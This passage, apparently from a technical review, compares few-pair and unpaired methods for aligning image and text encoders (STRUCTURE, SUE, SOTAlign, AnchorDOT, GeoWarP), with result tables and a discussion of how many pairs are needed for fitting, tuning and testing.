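| CSA, most similar layers, with STRUCTURE | 91.7 | 26.8 | 17.0 | 56.1 | 43.1 |

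The linear-map scores quoted earlier, such as 24.7% on ImageNet, were obtained with STRUCTURE. The choice of layers made little difference on its own, while the STRUCTURE penalty more than doubled accuracy on ImageNet and nearly doubled the rate of correct first captions. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network changed almost nothing when STRUCTURE was used (25.1% on ImageNet).

Even without STRUCTURE's penalty, CSA was much better than the plain linear map on ImageNet, and it gained less when the penalty was added. CSA has its own restriction, since it keeps only directions that correlate across the pairs. Any sensible restriction might therefore give the linear map part of the benefit it got from STRUCTURE.

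Eighty thousand pairs is a large dataset for a hospital or a small laboratory. The penalty also becomes less reliable with less data. Gröger and colleagues prove that its value on N training items differs from its value on the whole distribution by at most an amount proportional to 1/√N. That bound is ten times looser with 800 items than with 80,000.

### Fewer coordinates with SUE

*Learning Shared Representations from Unpaired Data* (Yacobi, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SUE, which takes most of its information from unpaired items and uses about 500 pairs. *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (Kordes and Dorent, 2026) describes SUE as having three stages.

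The first stage builds separate graphs for images and texts, linking each item to its neighbours, with stronger links between closer items. For each graph, P is the table of step probabilities for a random walk along the links. The method finds lists of values v, with one value per item, that satisfy Pv = λv with λ close to 1. Averaging the values of an item's neighbours then gives nearly the item's own value, so v changes slowly across the graph. An item's values in several such lists become its new coordinates, called a spectral embedding.

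In the earlier example of three animals and three vehicles, the main coordinate is positive for all the animals and negative for all the vehicles, but the signs could equally be reversed, since −v satisfies the same equation. One known pair is enough to match the signs in the image graph to those in the text graph. The method can work with few pairs because the map between the two sets of coordinates has few free parameters. If each item has 10 coordinates instead of 768, an orthogonal map has only 45.

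In the second stage, SUE uses the pairs to connect the two sets of coordinates by canonical correlation analysis (CCA). In the third, it trains a small network on unpaired items to reduce the remaining difference between the two distributions.

SUE depends heavily on the graphs having the same shape. Kordes and Dorent object that image and text encoders agree on which items are close but not on how close they are, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić had found. If the strengths of the links differ, the slow coordinates can differ too, and a few hundred pairs can't repair coordinates that mix up different content. There is also less evidence for SUE than for the other methods because, according to *SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026), it was tested on images and texts with one dataset and one task at a time.

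### A linear map as a teacher

SOTAlign uses more pairs, 10,000 by default, along with up to a million unpaired images and texts. It first fits a linear map to the pairs by Procrustes, CCA or contrastive training. Roschmann and colleagues found that such maps were already surprisingly good. The map then acts as a teacher for two trainable layers, one for each encoder. For every batch of unpaired images and texts, the teacher computes a table of cosines between all the images and all the texts, and training pushes the layers to produce a table that implies similar matches.

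The method uses optimal transport to read matches from a table. A small example shows why nearest neighbours are less suitable:

| Photo | Similarity to "people outdoors" | Similarity to "a market stall" |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Beach | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Both photos have "people outdoors" as their nearest caption. Captions that are close to nearly everything are common in high-dimensional spaces, where they are known as hubs. Optimal transport instead divides each photo among the captions so that every caption also receives a total share of 1. It chooses the shares P(i, j) that maximise

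Σ P(i, j) K(i, j) − ε Σ P(i, j) log P(i, j),

where K is the table of similarities and a larger ε spreads the shares more evenly. With ε = 0.1, 88% of the market photo goes to "a market stall" and 12% to "people outdoors", and the beach photo has the opposite shares. The general caption can no longer take both photos.

SOTAlign's loss is the sum of two terms. The first decreases as the layers match the known pairs better, and the second, multiplied by a weight α, measures how far the layers' shares are from the teacher's. Forcing the two tables of cosines to be equal would make the layers copy the teacher, including its mistakes. Comparing the shares lets the layers change the cosines as long as the resulting matches are similar.

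Roschmann and colleagues also derive a simple formula for how this part of the loss changes with the table. It is the layers' shares minus the teacher's, all divided by ε, so training lowers the similarity of any match to which the layers give a larger share than the teacher does. The formula saves enough memory for batches of tens of thousands of items.

SOTAlign reports that its method clearly outperforms methods that use only the pairs, as well as other methods that add unpaired data. In one test, the unpaired images came from ImageNet and the unpaired captions from Conceptual 12M, and adding them improved retrieval on COCO. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on hidden pairs in the unpaired data.

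Kordes and Dorent point out that the teacher limits what can be learned. With 10,000 pairs, a linear map between typical encoders is well determined, but 100 pairs provide reliable information about at most 100 directions, and the map then matches unpaired items much less accurately.

### Distilled optimal transport

Kordes and Dorent designed their own method, AnchorDOT, for 100 to 500 pairs. It combines relative representations with optimal transport:

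1. Use the known pairs as anchors, and describe every unpaired image and text by its similarities to them.
2. Compare these descriptions by cosine and find the optimal transport shares between all the unpaired images and all the unpaired texts.
3. Train two small encoders on the original embeddings, with the shares as targets. If 60% of a photo goes to one caption and 40% to another, training draws it towards both in that proportion. The known pairs count as certain matches.

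The last step is called distillation because it transfers the result of a large calculation to a small model. Afterwards, a new image needs only one pass through the image encoder and, unlike with ASIF, no stored anchors.

The anchors alone give no information about directions outside the subspace they span. If an image embedding changes only in such a direction, its similarities to the anchors stay the same, and so does its description in step 1. But the encoders in step 3 receive the whole embedding. Thousands of matched images and texts differ in many directions the anchors don't cover, so training can connect some of those too. GeoWarP gains from unpaired data in much the same way when it refits its map to thousands of guessed matches.

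Random anchors also tend to repeat each other. If 40 of 100 anchors are indoor scenes, the similarities count indoor content 40 times. Kordes and Dorent correct for this by calculating the matrix M, the average of aaᵀ over the anchors a, and replacing the plain similarity x·a with

xᵀ M^(−γ/2) a.

At γ = 0, this is the usual cosine for embeddings of length 1. At γ = 1, the dot product of two descriptions matches that of the original embeddings, up to scale. At γ = 2, the correction amounts to whitening. The match at γ = 1 holds exactly only if M is invertible, which requires at least as many anchors as dimensions. With 500 anchors in a 768-dimensional space, it can hold only inside the subspace that the anchors span.

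Step 2 only needs to store one number uᵢ per image and one number vⱼ per text, even though 100,000 images and 100,000 texts have ten billion possible matches. The solution has the form exp((uᵢ + vⱼ − Cᵢⱼ)/ε), where C is 1 minus the cosine, so the rest can be recalculated when necessary.

According to the paper, AnchorDOT outperforms existing methods given the same number of pairs on Flickr30k, COCO and ChEBI-20, a collection of molecules with written descriptions. With the anchors held fixed, optimal transport also matched items more accurately than nearest neighbours or simpler corrections for hubs.

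The equal shares help, but they also cause mismatches when a topic is more common in one collection than in the other. If 30% of the captions are about food but only 10% of the photos show any, most of the food captions have to be matched with photos of something else. Kordes and Dorent assume that both collections are random samples of the same underlying set of image-text pairs, although the samples need not contain any actual pairs. GeoWarP's one-to-one matching has the same problem with unbalanced collections.

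### GeoWarP with 0 to 1,000 pairs

GeoWarP can use known pairs in both of its main stages. When it matches 30 image clusters with 30 text clusters, it adds the known pairs to the two lists and keeps their order fixed. The centred kernel alignment (CKA) of the enlarged lists then contains an extra score for every possible match between an image centre a and a text centre b:

2 Σ K(a, x̂ₖ) L(b, ŷₖ),

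where the sum runs over the known pairs (x̂ₖ, ŷₖ), and K and L are centred similarities. The score is high if a and b have similar relations to the known pairs, as in a comparison of relative representations. The search is no harder than before, because there are still only 30 items to match.

In the Procrustes steps, the known pairs together count as much as all the guessed matches in the batch. With 10,000 guesses and 20 known pairs, each known pair has the weight of 500 guesses. If there were only one known pair, it would have the weight of all 10,000, so with very few pairs, a badly captioned photo could do noticeable harm.

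Schnaus and colleagues used DINOv2-B and Qwen3-8B on COCO to compare this version with seven other methods: a linear map, an orthogonal map, ASIF, local CKA, SUE, STRUCTURE and SOTAlign. All received the same pairs, from 1 to 1,000. The table shows how many times larger the best competitor's FOSCTTM was.

| Known pairs | Best competitor's error relative to GeoWarP's |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 | 14 to 28 times |
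| 50 | 5.4 times |
| 100 | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 | slightly above 1 (orthogonal map) |

Competitors needed 100 to 500 pairs to match what GeoWarP achieved with none, and SUE didn't match it even with 1,000. Without pairs, GeoWarP classified 79.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Only STRUCTURE and the orthogonal map reached that accuracy, and they needed 500 pairs. With 20 pairs, GeoWarP did at least as well as five of the seven competitors did with 1,000.

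The near-tie at 1,000 pairs fits the count at the start of this section. DINOv2-B has 768 dimensions and Qwen3-8B 4,096. An orthogonal map from the smaller space to the larger has about 2.9 million free parameters, but each pair gives 4,096 equations, so 768 exact, independent pairs still determine it. With 1,000 pairs, the guessed matches can therefore add little. Any further improvement would have to come from averaging out noise or using a more flexible map.

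Below that number, the comparison partly measures the value of unpaired data. GeoWarP also had about 41,000 unpaired images and as many unpaired texts, while the linear and orthogonal maps, ASIF and local CKA used only the pairs. The comparison is fair for someone who has such collections, but someone with only 100 pairs can't expect the same gain. Some competitors also had far fewer pairs than they were intended for. SOTAlign normally uses 10,000 pairs and STRUCTURE tens of thousands.

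GeoWarP also benefited from the choice of encoders. Without pairs, DINOv2-B and Qwen3-8B reached 79.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the average over all 21 encoder combinations was 47.4%. The finding that geometry can replace 100 to 500 pairs therefore applies to two encoders that already align unusually well.

Yin and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the same two encoders. Their method, which pools several encoders before the search, used no pairs and matched an orthogonal map that used 200 to 500. This supports the general size of the effect, but the check is not fully independent because they took the competing methods from GeoWarP's published code. Neither comparison includes AnchorDOT, so it is still unclear which method works best with 100 pairs.

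### The first ten pairs

Yin and colleagues also added known pairs to their pooled method and averaged the error over 21 encoder combinations and five runs. The last row shows the error for separate orthogonal maps fitted to all the true pairs in half of COCO's training set.

| Known pairs | FOSCTTM | Standard deviation between runs | Wrong captions ahead, out of 40,504 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0040 | about 400 |
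| 1 | 0.0083 | 0.0035 | about 340 |
| 10 | 0.0058 | 0.0002 | about 230 |
| 100 | 0.0056 | 0.0001 | about 230 |
| 1,000 | 0.0045 | less than 0.0001 | about 180 |
| 41,391, orthogonal maps | 0.0036 | less than 0.0001 | about 150 |

Ten pairs nearly halved the error, and the next 90 hardly changed it. Without pairs, two of the five runs had errors of 0.0055 and 0.0060, while the other three had errors between 0.0116 and 0.0147. With ten pairs, all five had errors between 0.0056 and 0.0061. The pairs made no real difference to the two good runs but lowered the error of the other three to the same level.

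The first few pairs seem to help mainly by steering the search towards the better of several possible solutions, which takes very little information. Reducing the error further means correcting the map in many separate directions, which takes hundreds or thousands of pairs. The benefit of the first ten pairs also depends on the search already being close to a good solution. A method that fits a map to the pairs alone has no nearby solution to start from, and ten pairs give it almost no information about most directions.

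### Other encoders and other subjects

The same number of pairs can be enough for one combination of encoders and too few for another. In the runs by Yin and colleagues, GeoWarP without any pairs scored 0.014 (lower is better) for DINOv2-B and Qwen3-8B, but 0.447, close to chance, for iBOT-B and MPNet. A thousand pairs reduced the second score to 0.0227, still worse than the first combination's score with none. Someone who can choose between encoders may gain more from a better choice than from collecting hundreds of pairs.

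The subject of the data matters even more. When Yin and colleagues fitted orthogonal maps to all the training pairs, the FOSCTTM was still 0.15 on ROCOv2, a collection of radiology images with captions, and 0.056 on molecules and their descriptions. Both maps would fail the 0.05 cutoff that Yin and colleagues use on COCO. More pairs of the same kind would probably not help much, and possibly no number would be enough, because the limit seems to come from the encoders or from the restriction to an orthogonal map. A more flexible map might do better, and AnchorDOT's reported gains on molecules are some evidence for this.

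What the pairs show also matters. If a subject makes up 1% of a collection, a random sample of 100 pairs has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing it. With 500 pairs, the chance falls below 1%. Choosing the pairs deliberately takes less work than collecting more. One can cluster the unpaired photos, pick one or two from each cluster and write captions for them. Maniparambil and colleagues found that a similar selection helped in caption matching.

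Gröger and colleagues similarly conclude, from larger numbers of pairs, that covering the right field matters more than the amount of data. Adding a few labelled examples per class from the target field to their COCO pairs largely closed the gap to models trained on hundreds of millions of pairs. The added examples contain the names of the classes in the test, as they did when ASIF improved on satellite images, which makes the result less surprising. Even so, a hundred pairs from the target field can help more than thousands of everyday photos.

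Pairs from other sources can't teach the map distinctions that are missing from their captions. If no caption mentions a dog breed, the map has to place beagle photos near the word "beagle" by extending what it learned from other words. This works only to the extent that the two encoders arrange the breeds similarly.

### Class names or exact captions?

Broad classes need very few pairs. The map that scored 79.6% on CIFAR-10 was fitted without any, and the ten classes in that test are as different as ships and frogs. When Schnaus and colleagues generated pictures from captions, adding as many as 100 pairs mainly improved individual objects and scene details.

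Yin and colleagues fitted orthogonal maps to 41,391 true image-text pairs. Averaged over twelve combinations of encoders, these maps ranked a correct caption first for 36.0% of the Flickr30k images and the correct image first for 29.2% of the captions, and reached 19.3% accuracy on ImageNet. These results show roughly how well an orthogonal map can align the encoders when pairs are no longer scarce.

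The linear map with STRUCTURE reached 65.8% and 53.7% on Flickr30k with about twice as many pairs. The encoders were also different, so the more flexible map and the extra pairs may not account for all of the gain. Still, the result suggests that maps more flexible than a rotation are worth considering when tens of thousands of pairs are available. Both scores are well below CLIP's, so none of these methods replaces training on hundreds of millions of pairs when the exact caption matters.

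How many pairs are enough also depends on the score. In the results above, going from 1,000 pairs to 41,391 lowered the FOSCTTM only from 0.0045 to 0.0036, but the rank-1 score could still have improved a good deal. A number of pairs can therefore be called "enough" only for a particular task and score.

### Pairs for tuning and checking

The number of pairs a paper reports usually includes only those used to fit the map. Researchers often use more pairs to choose settings, which a user with 100 pairs in total would also have to find. Roschmann and colleagues chose SOTAlign's weight α from three values by testing retrieval on Conceptual Captions 3M. Choosing layers for STRUCTURE takes about 5,000 pairs, which usually come from the training set. That is easy with 80,000 training pairs but impossible with 100.

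GeoWarP used the same settings in all experiments, and Schnaus and colleagues didn't adjust them on validation data. But they designed the method partly by using known pairs to compare solvers, starting points and refinements. One of the three test cases was COCO with DINOv2-B and Qwen3-8B, the same combination used in the few-pair experiment. This probably had little effect on the results, since most settings worked well over a wide range of values, but a new combination of encoders would be a cleaner test.

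Pairs can also help in choosing encoders by their CKA, but this score is unreliable with few pairs. Schnaus and colleagues normally used 10,000 pairs and warn that their scores based on 123 to 168 pairs have much higher variance.

A linear map can fit a small set of pairs perfectly and still be useless for new images, so it has to be tested on pairs that weren't used to fit it. With 100 pairs, one solution is to fit the map on 80, test it on the other 20, and repeat until every pair has been in the test set once. The final map can then be fitted to all 100. Yin and colleagues needed 36 minutes for one GeoWarP fit on a 20-core processor, so five rounds would take about three hours.

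Twenty pairs are enough for a rough check of a map between the encoders, because one can rank each image's correct caption against thousands of unpaired captions. If the map were random, the fraction of wrong captions ranked above the correct one would be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The average over 20 test images would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.065, and would fall below 0.3 only about once in a thousand tries. An average of 0.05 would therefore rule out a random map.

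Choosing between two decent maps takes many more pairs. If a map ranks the right caption first for 20% of images, a test with 100 pairs has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so it can't reliably distinguish that map from one that succeeds for 25%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 1,600 pairs, which is more than any few-pair method except STRUCTURE and SOTAlign uses for fitting.
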